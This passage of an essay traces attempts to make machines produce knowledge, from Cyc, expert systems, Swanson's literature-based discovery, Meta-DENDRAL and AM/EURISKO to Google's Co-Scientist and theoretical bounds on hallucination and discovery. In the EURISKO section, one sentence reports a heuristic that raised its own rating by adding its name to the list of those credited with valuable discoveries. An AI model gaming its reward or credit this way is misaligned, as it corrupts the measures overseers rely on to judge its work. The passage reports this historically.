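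Customers did eventually pay to use Cyc. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a search for insider dealing in which Cyc flagged two people because a company chart showed that they had once sat next to each other. The link depended on the common-sense knowledge that people who sit side by side know each other. But staff still had to interview specialists and read company documents for each new application, and Lenat said in 2018 that the first stage usually took 6 to 18 months. Knowledge acquisition was still a bottleneck after more than thirty years of work on common sense.

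In an archival history of Cyc, quoted by Tsai (2025) in *Obituary for Cyc*, Yuxi Liu concludes that the project failed. Liu puts the effort at 2,000 person-years and about 30 million statements. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon have enough knowledge to begin learning for itself by reading and running experiments, but Liu finds that this never happened. Liu also found that the known commercial uses relied on ordinary expert-system and database methods, and that Cyc never took part in public benchmark tests. Marcus, who has long argued for combining explicit rules with neural networks, is more sympathetic. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, he credits Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make the rule-based approach work.

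Lenat's team did not publish results on the same test with one million rules and then with 25 million, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cyc became less brittle as its knowledge grew. A defender can always reply that Cyc needed still more rules. The project is much better evidence of how much work the remedy of adding rules requires, since Cyc could not take over the work of learning even with 25 times the planned number.

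### The collapse of the market and the systems that survived

Success at Digital helped create a boom in the 1980s. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985, and forecasters expected $800 million by 1990. Forecasts for the whole AI industry in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts the actual figure at about $400 million.

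The limits of the programs explain only part of this failure. Many suppliers wrote their software in Lisp, a language popular in universities, but few corporate departments could use it or connect it to their databases. Some customers had bought special computers to run it, and cheaper general-purpose machines soon caught up. The American military cut its research spending. Many of the suppliers' founders were academics with little experience of running a business. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck also contributed, because suppliers sold empty inference engines as finished products and most customers needed months of expensive help to fill them. Phillips concludes that companies put very few of the expert systems of the 1980s into use. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, likewise describe their own system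 as one of very few rule-based systems to become operational.

The technique remained in use after the expert systems industry died out. *Knowledge Science and Technology* (Gaines, 2000) describes how suppliers built it into ordinary business software under the name "business rules", which let managers write company procedures, tax codes or building codes into a program. The paper also describes an expert system that monitored fermentation tanks at the drug company Eli Lilly. Colleagues called it "Phil in a box" because it reached the same conclusions as Phil, an experienced employee who retired in 1993. It saved him 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant if a tank had a problem or the program's conclusion was uncertain.

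Rule-based programs still calculate tax, screen loan applications and warn pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations. The rules are often laws or policies already written down, so the bottleneck is much less severe. A bank or tax office also needs to show exactly which rule led to a decision. Few people now call these programs artificial intelligence, which makes the record of expert systems look worse than it was.

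### From expert systems to machines in general

Expert systems relied on people to supply their knowledge and keep it current, and they made foolish mistakes outside their subject. These failures don't show that machine intelligence will always be a limited tool unless their causes are present in every kind of machine, including ones that acquire knowledge in other ways.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart offered a reason to think so in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine*. As Phillips summarises it, they argued that computers remain at a rule-following stage that human experts leave behind. A learner driver may change gear at the speeds given in a manual, while an experienced driver changes gear without thinking of any speed. If expertise is like this, a programmer who asks an expert for rules will get something closer to a beginner's knowledge, however long the interview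 lasts.

XCON gives this argument mixed support. As the Dreyfus brothers would expect, Digital's experts could not list everything they knew. But when they saw a mistake, they could say what was wrong, and the rules that McDermott wrote from their answers worked, so they could put much of their unspoken knowledge into words. Configuring computers may be an unusually favourable case, since engineers had designed both the parts and the constraints on fitting them together. The argument is more convincing for tasks such as recognising a face, which people do well but can explain very little.

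Even if the brothers were right about expertise, a machine might still be able to have it. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to state the rules of medicine or driving for it. The claim that expertise cannot be put into explicit rules is a good explanation of why expert systems fell short, but a weak reason to expect systems that don't use such rules to fall short too.

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the opposite lesson from brittleness, arguing that a program fails outside its subject because it has nothing more general to fall back on, and that with enough general knowledge it would fail less abruptly. McCarthy agreed that common sense was missing but thought researchers did not yet know how to express it, so adding more statements would not be enough. Cyc's history fits McCarthy's view better, because Lenat had to change the logic he used so much along the way. In *Remembering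 Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees wholeheartedly that AI needs a great deal of knowledge of the world, but treats how to encode and use it as a separate question.

Supporters of machine learning answered that question by no longer having people write the rules. By 2016, when MIT Technology Review described hand-written rules as old-fashioned, neural networks already dominated the field. Lenat had written Cyc by hand because he expected published text to lack common sense, which writers leave out. Language models have since tested that expectation fairly directly. A current model can explain why half a table is not a table, although its developers never entered a rule about tables. Writers seldom state such facts, but what they write depends on them, and a model trained on enough text evidently learns many of them.

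The bottleneck, then, was a limit on hand-written knowledge, not on machines. Developers still have to update language models, but they can train them on new text instead of revising thousands of rules one by one. The cause of brittleness is less clear. Hand-written rules cannot fully explain it, because systems that learn can also fail without warning on unfamiliar cases, and the models of 2026 still perform unevenly.

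None of this refutes the search view, because a model that learns from text still learns from what people wrote. McCarthy's cholera patient is a poor test for such a model because any medical textbook gives fluid replacement as the first step. A model that gives this advice may have reasoned about what happens to the patient over two weeks, or it may be repeating the textbook.

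## Programs that drew new findings from recorded knowledge

Together, the books in a library imply conclusions that appear in none of them. One author may report half of an argument and an author in a different field the other half, and whoever combines the two has a new finding without doing an experiment. If search and correlation can produce findings like this, a machine could be a search tool and still give people knowledge they didn't have.

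### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, began looking for such arguments systematically in the 1980s. One group of medical papers might show that a factor A changes some condition B in the body, and another group that B affects a disease C. Together they suggest that A might affect C. If neither group cites the other, and no later paper cites both, quite possibly nobody has noticed the connection. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call such groups complementary, because their findings fit together, and noninteractive, because no citations connect them.

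Swanson's first case, in 1986, was Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels in the fingers close up in the cold. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, retraces his search. A few papers on Raynaud's reported that patients had unusually viscous blood and unusually stiff red cells. Swanson then searched the literature on these two properties for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil changed both. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds a third link through platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots.

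| Link (B) | In patients with Raynaud's (C) | Effect of fish oil (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Blood viscosity | Raised | Lowers it |
| Flexibility of red cells | Reduced | Increases it |
| Clumping of platelets | Raised | Lowers it |

Fish oil shifts each abnormal property in the opposite direction, so it might help. This gives doctors a reason to run a trial, but Swanson and Smalheiser caution that it proves nothing. For example, thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, in which case thinning it would not help.

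DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, reported a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They timed how long it took in the cold for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no other disease behind it, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of 11 taking fish oil, compared with one of nine taking olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease did not benefit.

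Swanson (1989) presented the trial as support for the method in a letter to a journal, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial does support it, but the comparison in primary Raynaud's involved only 20 people. The researchers also gave a somewhat different reason from Swanson's for expecting a benefit, which was that fish oil improves the response of blood vessels to a poor blood supply. Few people followed up the trial. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found only five: three about searching text, the trial itself, and one that found no significant effect in patients with a rarer syndrome that includes Raynaud's.

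Swanson's second case had more influence on medicine. In 1988 he listed 11 indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. Swanson and Smalheiser count more than 12 research groups that later found low magnesium in migraine patients or an improvement when patients took supplements. In this case, though, a few papers had already linked the two directly. Swanson's *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (2011) reports that three of these papers had received two citations in total before 1988. They received about 57 in the following ten years, nearly all from papers that also cited Swanson. Part of the achievement was therefore retrieval, which was still useful because doctors had overlooked the papers.

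### Choosing among millions of links

Swanson first compared titles by hand. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, which took the titles of papers on A and on C from MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, and listed the words that appeared in both sets. It ignored about 5,000 words that were too common to be informative. A person then had to decide which of the remaining words pointed to a real connection, which Swanson and Smalheiser thought required a high level of expertise in the subject.

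Wren's program searched 12.9 million MEDLINE records for 112,805 diseases, drugs, genes and other items. These can form about 6.4 billion pairs, and fewer than one pair in 500 had ever appeared together in a record. But a few items, such as "blood", appear with almost everything, so nearly any two items are linked indirectly through one of them. It is therefore easy to find indirect links, but hard to judge which are worth a researcher's time.

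Wren tried to do this with a measure from information theory. If two terms each appear in 10% of records, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 3%, the link between them scores 3. An indirect link can be no more informative than its weaker half, so Wren took the lower of the two scores for each shared term, then averaged these across all the shared terms. This moved vague terms down the list and specific ones up, but it didn't put Swanson's discoveries near the top. Fish oil came 1,512th among the items related to Raynaud's, and magnesium came 458th for migraine. A plain count of shared terms ranked them higher, at 1,025th and 166th.

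By these measures, software alone would probably not have brought fish oil to anyone's attention. Wren also says that Swanson started with both Raynaud's and fish oil in mind, whereas *EpiphaNet* describes a search that began with Raynaud's and led to fish oil. If Wren is right, the search contributed even less to the discovery.

### Meta-DENDRAL's rules of chemistry

Meta-DENDRAL, the companion to the chemistry program DENDRAL, started from measurements rather than from written statements like those Swanson joined, and it produced general rules that nobody had written down. Its input was the known structures and mass spectra of a set of compounds. For each fragment in a spectrum, the program listed the breaks in the molecule that could have produced it. It then looked for a rule that would explain many of these breaks. It began with a very general pattern and added details about the atoms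 near the break as long as they improved the fit. Finally, it merged overlapping rules and dropped or tightened those that predicted fragments missing from the data.

Chemists first narrowed Meta-DENDRAL's search, for example by telling the program to ignore breaks in double bonds. It recovered the known rules for two families of compounds that they already understood. It then produced new rules for three families of steroids, the ketoandrostanes, and Bruce Buchanan and his colleagues published these rules in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls the program one of the earliest demonstrations that a machine could infer scientifically meaningful rules from data.

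The new rules count as useful discoveries, since chemists could use them to interpret compounds outside the original set. BACON, which King also discusses, is a weaker case. It searched tables of numbers for ratios and products that stayed constant, and so recovered Kepler's law that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of its orbital period. (Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it, and 5.2³ and 11.86² are both about 141.) But the law was over 350 years old, and BACON's builders knew which two columns of numbers to give it. For both programs, people chose the problem and the terms used to describe it.

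### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, who later started Cyc, wanted a program that would choose its own problems. His program AM, which he described in a Stanford thesis in 1976, began with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets, lists and ways of combining them, and about 250 rules of thumb, or heuristics, for exploring them. Each concept had a record with spaces for its definition, examples, related concepts that were more general or more specific, and a rating of how interesting it was. AM also kept a list of tasks, such as "find examples of this concept", each with a priority based on the reasons for doing it. The program took the task with the highest priority and applied the relevant heuristics, which might fill in a record, define a new concept or add more tasks to the list.

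AM started from collections of the same size and arrived at counting numbers, then multiplication, and then, by reversing multiplication, divisors. One heuristic recommended looking at extreme cases, so AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. Only 1 has a single divisor. Numbers with two divisors, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, are the primes, and numbers with three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are the squares of primes. AM could not prove anything, but it went on to conjecture that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had suggested in 1742. It also singled out numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat did not recognise these, but the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them decades earlier.

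AM had no mathematics books to copy from, so it did not retrieve these results. But they were new only to the program, and after exploring number theory it produced fewer and fewer interesting concepts. Lenat thought this was because its heuristics suited sets and lists, and AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics for exploring them.

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics as records like any other concept, so it could alter and rate them too. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction game in which players design a fleet of warships on a fixed budget. In 1981 Lenat won a national tournament with a fleet of slow, heavily armed ships that experienced players thought absurd. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again. Lenat had removed unpromising results from the program's output each morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit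 and EURISKO 40%. One of the program's heuristics gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for valuable discoveries, a kind of fault now familiar in systems that learn from reward.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna's *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984) compared Lenat's general description of AM with the details he gave of the program and found that the two did not match. The description suggested a simple, uniform procedure guided by general heuristics, but important steps depended on special-purpose code that the account left vague or did not mention. This matters a great deal for judging what AM found, because if a programmer who knows number theory writes a rule that leads to numbers, the rule may already contain the discovery, even if the programmer didn't intend it. Ritchie and Hanna also complained that other researchers couldn't build on the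 work without knowing what the program did.

Lenat and John Seely Brown gave their own explanation in the same issue of the journal, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program and made new concepts largely by making small changes to the text of old ones. One of their examples is a test for whether two lists are equal, which has two conditions: the first items must be equal, and so must the lists that remain when those items are removed. Deleting the first condition leaves a test that ignores what the items are and only checks whether the two lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number.

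Such lucky results were common because Lisp grew out of the mathematics of functions, so a short Lisp program has a good chance of meaning something in mathematics. As AM's concepts became longer, small random changes were far more likely to produce nonsense, and the discoveries dried up. On this explanation, much of AM's mathematical knowledge was in the language Lenat had chosen. EURISKO had the same problem with heuristics, which were long and clumsy in Lisp, and Lenat had to redesign the notation for them so that small changes would be meaningful again. King thinks the underlying problem, how a machine can change the language in which it represents things, is still unsolved.

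### Google's Co-Scientist

Language models have removed one of these restrictions. They work in ordinary scientific English, so nobody has to design a notation before the search can begin. Juraj Gottweis and colleagues at Google used this in Co-Scientist, a system they described in *Nature* in May 2026 after releasing early results the year before. A researcher gives it a goal in words, and several copies of Google's Gemini model, each with its own instructions, work on it in a loop. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the main steps:

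1. One agent reads the literature and proposes hypotheses, while another groups similar ones so that the search covers a wide range.
2. A reviewing agent criticises each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
3. A ranking agent sets hypotheses against each other in pairs, sometimes with a simulated debate, and turns the results into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Under the Elo formula, a hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of comparisons between them.
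4. A further agent combines and rewrites the best hypotheses, which then re-enter the tournament.

Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases. The tournament is in effect a new way to solve Wren's problem of having too many links to choose from. Language models pick the winners, so a high rating reflects a model's assessment of the argument for a hypothesis, based on the literature. An experiment is still needed to show whether the hypothesis is true. Some researchers use the system much as Swanson might have. Filippo Menolascina at the University of Edinburgh uses it to search papers on liver disease for overlooked links, according to Google DeepMind's *Accelerating discovery of liver disease mechanisms* (2026).

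The laboratory results so far are encouraging but early. Co-Scientist proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells. One of them, the melanoma drug binimetinib, halved the viability of a line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of only 7 nanomolar. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the leukaemia tests used cell lines and that rigorous preclinical and clinical tests would have to come before any use as a treatment.

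The system suggested three kinds of protein as drug targets for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Gary Peltz of Stanford University tested drugs against them on small clusters of human liver cells. Drugs for two of the three targets reduced the scarring, while two drugs that Peltz had picked himself did not. Five drugs are too few to show whether the system chooses better than a scientist. ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025) also reports an objection that people had already studied the successful drugs for this use. If so, the result resembles Swanson's work on magnesium, in which a search drew attention to neglected research.

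### How new was the finding about phage tails?

Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how the same stretches of DNA had spread to different species of bacteria, a question José Penadés and Tiago Costa were studying at Imperial College London. These stretches can build a protein shell for themselves, as a virus does, and move to other cells. But the shell has no tail, and without one it can't attach to a new cell and inject its DNA. Penadés and Costa's experiments had shown that the shells take tails from many kinds of phage, the viruses that infect bacteria. Since each tail fits only certain bacteria, a shell that can use different tails can enter different species.

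They had not published this when they put the question to Co-Scientist. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the mechanism Penadés and his colleagues had confirmed, and that some of its four other leading hypotheses led to new lines of research in their laboratories. Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says that the team had been thinking about the topic for over ten years. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) concludes that the system could not have had access to the result, because the researchers had withheld it while a patent was pending.

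But as ArnoldIT points out, the material given to the system included a 2023 paper by Penadés's team that contained a version of the hypothesis. That paper already reported that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. At the time, the researchers believed the DNA could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that the shells can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Penadés has said that "everything was already published, but in different bits", and that the system put the bits together.

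Horizons is therefore right that the answer was unpublished, but the steps leading to it were in print. The argument has the same form as Swanson's. The DNA acquires phage tails, and tails determine which species a particle can enter, so the DNA may spread between species by changing tails. By the definition used here this was a discovery, and it allows an unusually direct comparison with capable people, because the scientists who wrote the 2023 paper had not drawn the conclusion at once. The system may have succeeded partly because it ignored the restriction they had assumed. Hints may also have helped. According to Horizons, the researchers supplied their question, an introduction and a list of references, and people who already know an answer can easily hint at it through what they choose to mention.

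The comparison with ten years of human work is misleading because laboratories spend much of their time on experiments, and the system did none. One success also does not show how often such hypotheses are right. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, told Horizons that the study was more of a showcase. She was not surprised that an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing knowledge.

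### What a reader could have worked out

Swanson and Smalheiser argued that the possible connections between papers grow much faster than the number of papers. *Large Knowledge Model* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about 1.4 billion claims that a language model extracted from scientific papers, each with the reasoning behind it, for AI agents to search. Reading one claim a second without stopping would take 44 years, and the claims form about a billion billion pairs. No reader can find connections in such a collection as well as a machine can. The same kind of search in old papers has turned up forgotten answers to mathematical problems that specialists believed were open.

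This counts against the crude form of the search view, that a machine working only from the record can return only what somebody knew. It doesn't count against Farrell and colleagues' version, which allows for such findings. Mao's results also fit their point that people still do much of the choosing. *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions between papers on the atmospheres of distant planets, and a human reviewer found that only one of its 16 leading candidates was a real contradiction. If a conclusion depends on a measurement that nobody has made, no amount of searching can replace making it, which is why King gives a special place to Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own experiments.

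None of these programs exceeded human understanding. A chemist could read Meta-DENDRAL's rules, and any mathematician would recognise AM's primes. A biologist who has the 2023 paper and knows what a phage tail does can follow the argument about bacterial DNA in a few minutes. Anyone who thought of reading the two groups of papers together could make the fish-oil argument.

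## Theory: can a system trained on human knowledge go beyond it?

Swanson and Co-Scientist both reached conclusions that followed from papers already published. A defender of the search view can accept both cases and still believe that human writing sets an upper limit on any model trained on it. The main arguments for this limit concern how models learn and what kinds of reasoning they can do.

### Models as a cultural technology

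Farrell and colleagues base their comparison of large models with print and markets on a distinction between producing knowledge and passing it on. People produce knowledge by perceiving and acting on a changing world, forming theories, revising them as evidence comes in, and setting themselves new goals. Writing, libraries and the internet spread that knowledge, but people have to produce it first. On this view, large models are a technology for spreading knowledge, as library catalogues are.

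Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, makes the argument more bluntly and technically in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. Developers fit a language model to reproduce the distribution of its training text. A prompt picks out part of that distribution, and the answer is a sample of the text that tends to follow such a prompt. The model can respond to a prompt nobody has written before because it treats similar passages as the same. Shalizi thinks that fearing such a system will become a superintelligence makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues. Models supply what the historian Jacques Barzun called intellect, the stock of methods and formulas that earlier thinkers left behind, but not intelligence, which creates new ones. Barzun's example of intellect was the alphabet, which millions of people can learn but could never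 have invented.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a statistical model trained to do well on average trades accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. It therefore tends to be weakest on anything new, and may give no sign of this. For example, a model that sorts public comments on a proposed regulation will pick out the common complaints, but may miss the one letter that raises a problem nobody had considered. This would be a serious handicap in making discoveries, which are rare and new almost by definition.

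The argument explains well where models get their abilities, but it is weaker as evidence that they can't make discoveries. Shalizi includes markets on the same list of technologies, and notes that markets and scientific disciplines accomplish things no individual mind could. Shalizi leaves open whether models might too. The tendency to reproduce human text also comes mainly from the first stage of training. Shalizi accepts that developers can train a model towards a different distribution, as they do with reinforcement learning, and expects a great deal from this.

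### The leap to a new explanation

In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) grants the models much more but argues that they lack one of the three kinds of reasoning described by the philosopher Charles Peirce. By deduction, someone who knows that rain wets the street and that it rained last night can conclude that the street is wet. By induction, someone who finds the street wet after fifty rainy nights can infer the general rule. Abduction means inventing or choosing an explanation for an observation, as when someone sees a wet street in the morning and concludes that it probably rained. In Zahavy's view, models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for arriving at a new explanation.

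Zahavy's case study is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the measurements extremely well. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program searching the data for patterns would have found almost no errors to correct, and might well have explained the drift with an extra planet rather than a new geometry of space and time.

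Einstein instead imagined a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space, who would see dropped objects fall to the floor just as on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the equivalence principle. He could not have deduced the principle, because it was one of the premises of the new theory. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached it by simulating physical sensations, which a system trained on text cannot do. Future systems might get a substitute for this experience by acting inside realistic simulated worlds.

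The later work was instead a search for equations that would satisfy a list of physical requirements, which Einstein began with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann in 1912. They came close in 1913 but rejected the right approach because of a mistaken assumption about static gravitational fields, and Einstein did not complete the theory until 1915. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions, and could find mistakes like this one by testing different subsets of them.

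Zahavy ran no experiment, and a single historical case cannot show that models are incapable of the leap. Peirce's definition of abduction also covers ordinary hypotheses. Co-Scientist's proposal that bacterial DNA spreads by acquiring different phage tails explained a puzzling observation, so it was an abduction, although it needed no new concept. The claim is more plausible if limited to new fundamental concepts. Even then, Zahavy allows that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's absolute time and the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations. A contradiction between two accepted theories is a reason to look for a new one, even if every measurement fits. Einstein made the leap by imagining a fall, but that does not show it is the only way. Researchers can test the claim more directly by training models only on old texts.

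Zahavy limits the proposed remedy to the physical sciences. Mathematicians also need new ideas, but they find them by exploring abstract structures, so a lack of bodily experience should matter less in mathematics.

### What known premises imply

Behind much of the search view is the intuition that nobody can get more out of a machine than people put in. Information theory has an exact version of it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a fixed procedure f turns an input x into an output f(x), then

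K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c,

where c is a constant. A short program working on a short input can therefore never produce an output with much information in it, however long it runs.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the program AlphaZero to show why this is a poor measure of knowledge. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, without any human games. It became better than any human player, and its network ended up with megabytes of learned numbers that reflect openings, tactics and the values of pieces. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so by the formula AlphaZero learned almost nothing. The formula gives this result because it ignores how long a computation takes. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from AlphaZero's training, since the rules of chess already determine the best move in every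 position, but real players and programs don't have that power. Mathematicians don't have it either, so they learn something new when they derive theorems from axioms they already know.

A system built from known premises can reach unknown conclusions, but it is limited by the work needed to find and check them. For example, if a chess position typically allows 30 legal moves, there are about 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, counting both players' moves, and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight.

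Finzi and colleagues measured similar growth in an experiment with a row of 32 cells, each either on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They hid some of the starting cells from a language model and trained it to predict the row four steps later. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if the model had to try every combination of their values. Each hidden cell doubles the number of combinations, so ten hidden cells have 1,024.

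A system that cannot try every possibility needs a good way to choose which ones to try. DENDRAL's builders supplied this in the form of chemists' rules, while AlphaZero learned it from the results of its own games. The system also needs a way to recognise success, which takes little effort for some problems and a great deal for others. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, though finding them may be impractical, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line, but a proposed drug needs a clinical trial. Some facts cannot be found by search at all. For example, a system given only the rules of chess cannot work out who won the world championship in 1972.

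AlphaZero never learned from human text, so its success doesn't directly answer Shalizi's point that a language model is fitted to reproduce its source. Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues addresses that point more directly. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities for which symbol follows which. The model saw the sequences and the table with some entries missing. To predict the next symbol well, it had to estimate the missing entries from the sequence so far. The model learned to do this, even though the program that generated the sequences had the whole table and never estimated anything.

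The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever has pointed out that a detective novel has the same structure. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model must work out the murderer from the clues to predict the name reliably. Predicting a text may therefore require abilities that writing it did not. This removes one reason to believe in a strict limit. However, the symbol task was very small, and Finzi and colleagues caution that what a model learns this way may not help with a given new task.

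### Facts that appear only once

Deduction cannot help with facts that follow from no rule, so a model that has not read them cannot work them out. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls such facts arbitrary and gives the example of a person who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn the rule that makes 572 less than 120,523, even if it has never seen that pair of numbers. The paper proves that a model that imitates its source well must sometimes invent arbitrary facts.

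The proof starts with the Good–Turing estimate of how much is missing from the training data. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds, and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird will be a new species is about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, if a fifth of the factual statements in a training set appear exactly once, about a fifth of further statements from the same source will be new.

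The proof also uses calibration. Weather forecasters are calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability are, on average, equally probable in the source. If the source makes new statements a fifth of the time, a calibrated model must do so about as often. But it cannot tell which new statements are true, and the lunches people might have had vastly outnumber the ones they did have. Nearly all of the model's new statements about lunches will therefore be false. With probability of at least 1 − δ,

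rate of false statements ≥ once-seen rate − calibration error − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N).

Here N is the number of training statements, and m increases with the ratio of false statements to true ones. The third term on the right is negligible if m is large, and the last term allows for random variation in which statements the training set includes.

Researchers call these plausible but false statements hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala do not think hallucinations are inevitable in practice, despite the paper's title. Later training can reduce them by making the model less calibrated, and a model can consult a database. The theorem also gives no reason to expect errors on facts that appear many times in the training data or that follow from a rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the once-seen estimate to models that can decline to answer.

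Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, showed that calibration is not essential. Under similar assumptions, any model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, also produce false ones, and more training data alone does not prevent this. This seems to strongly support the search view, since a model could avoid error only by repeating its training data.

However, the result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for statements about what someone ate for lunch, but in science it rules out judging one hypothesis more plausible than another. The result also uses an unusual definition of a fact as any statement that the source could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence that could never appear there counts as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala note that a broader definition would not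 change their result, so the assumption of equal likelihood matters more.

### The frontier of plausible statements

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* because it leaves any learning method almost no chance of discovery. Chemists, for example, do not think every untried formula is equally likely to describe a real material. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide unseen statements into a fairly small frontier of plausible candidates and a vast remainder that is almost entirely false. The training data makes a frontier statement credible without settling whether it is true. Its chance of being true lies between a lower value, α, and an upper value, β.

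A model that works at the frontier of knowledge will make some errors. If each claim it proposes has an even chance of being true, it will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. If the chance is one in ten, it will produce nine. The model could improve the ratio by proposing only near-certain claims, but its discoveries would then be minor.

Uzunoglu and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound on the chance that a statement drawn from the model is a discovery, meaning that it is true and was not in the training data. The upper bound, or ceiling, is

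β × (once-seen rate + calibration error + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N)).

A calibrated model makes new statements only about as often as its source does, and at most a share β of those on the frontier can be expected to be true. The lower bound, or floor, is

α × (1 − ρ) × (once-seen rate − calibration error − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)).

The last bracket is Kalai and Vempala's bound again, used here as the minimum rate at which the model makes new statements of any kind. ρ is the share of these statements that fall outside the frontier, where they are almost certainly false. So the facts seen only once, which cause a calibrated model to make errors, also make it possible for the model to discover something.

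Suppose a model has 10,000 training statements, a once-seen rate of 0.2 and a calibration error of 0.02, and δ is 0.05, so that each bound holds with 95% probability. The square-root terms come to 0.035 for the ceiling and 0.054 for the floor. If the best frontier candidates have an even chance of being true (β = 0.5), the ceiling is

0.5 × (0.2 + 0.02 + 0.035) ≈ 0.13.

If the worst have one chance in ten (α = 0.1), half of the new statements fall outside the frontier (ρ = 0.5) and the term with m is negligible, the floor is

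0.1 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.02 − 0.054) ≈ 0.006.

At the floor, 1,000 draws would contain about 126 new statements. About 63 would fall outside the frontier, 57 would be plausible but false, and only six would be true. Those six are useful only if there is a way to identify them. A success rate of one in twenty would be very useful to a laboratory that can test a candidate in an hour, but the same model would be nearly useless if each candidate needed a clinical trial.

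These inputs are only illustrative. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so nobody can yet use the formulas to calculate how often a real model will make discoveries. The theory's clearest testable prediction is that models trained on more facts that appear only once in the training data should make more discoveries.

### Experiments with new materials and DNA

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this prediction by further training two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, in two sciences. In the first, the model had to work out a material's formula from its chemical elements, some required properties and the positions of its atoms, without being told which element was at each position. In one example the elements were iron, manganese, oxygen, phosphorus and antimony, and the answer was MnFe₃Sb₂(PO₄)₆. The training examples came from a November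 2024 version of a materials database. The test used formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, more than a year after both models' knowledge cutoffs.

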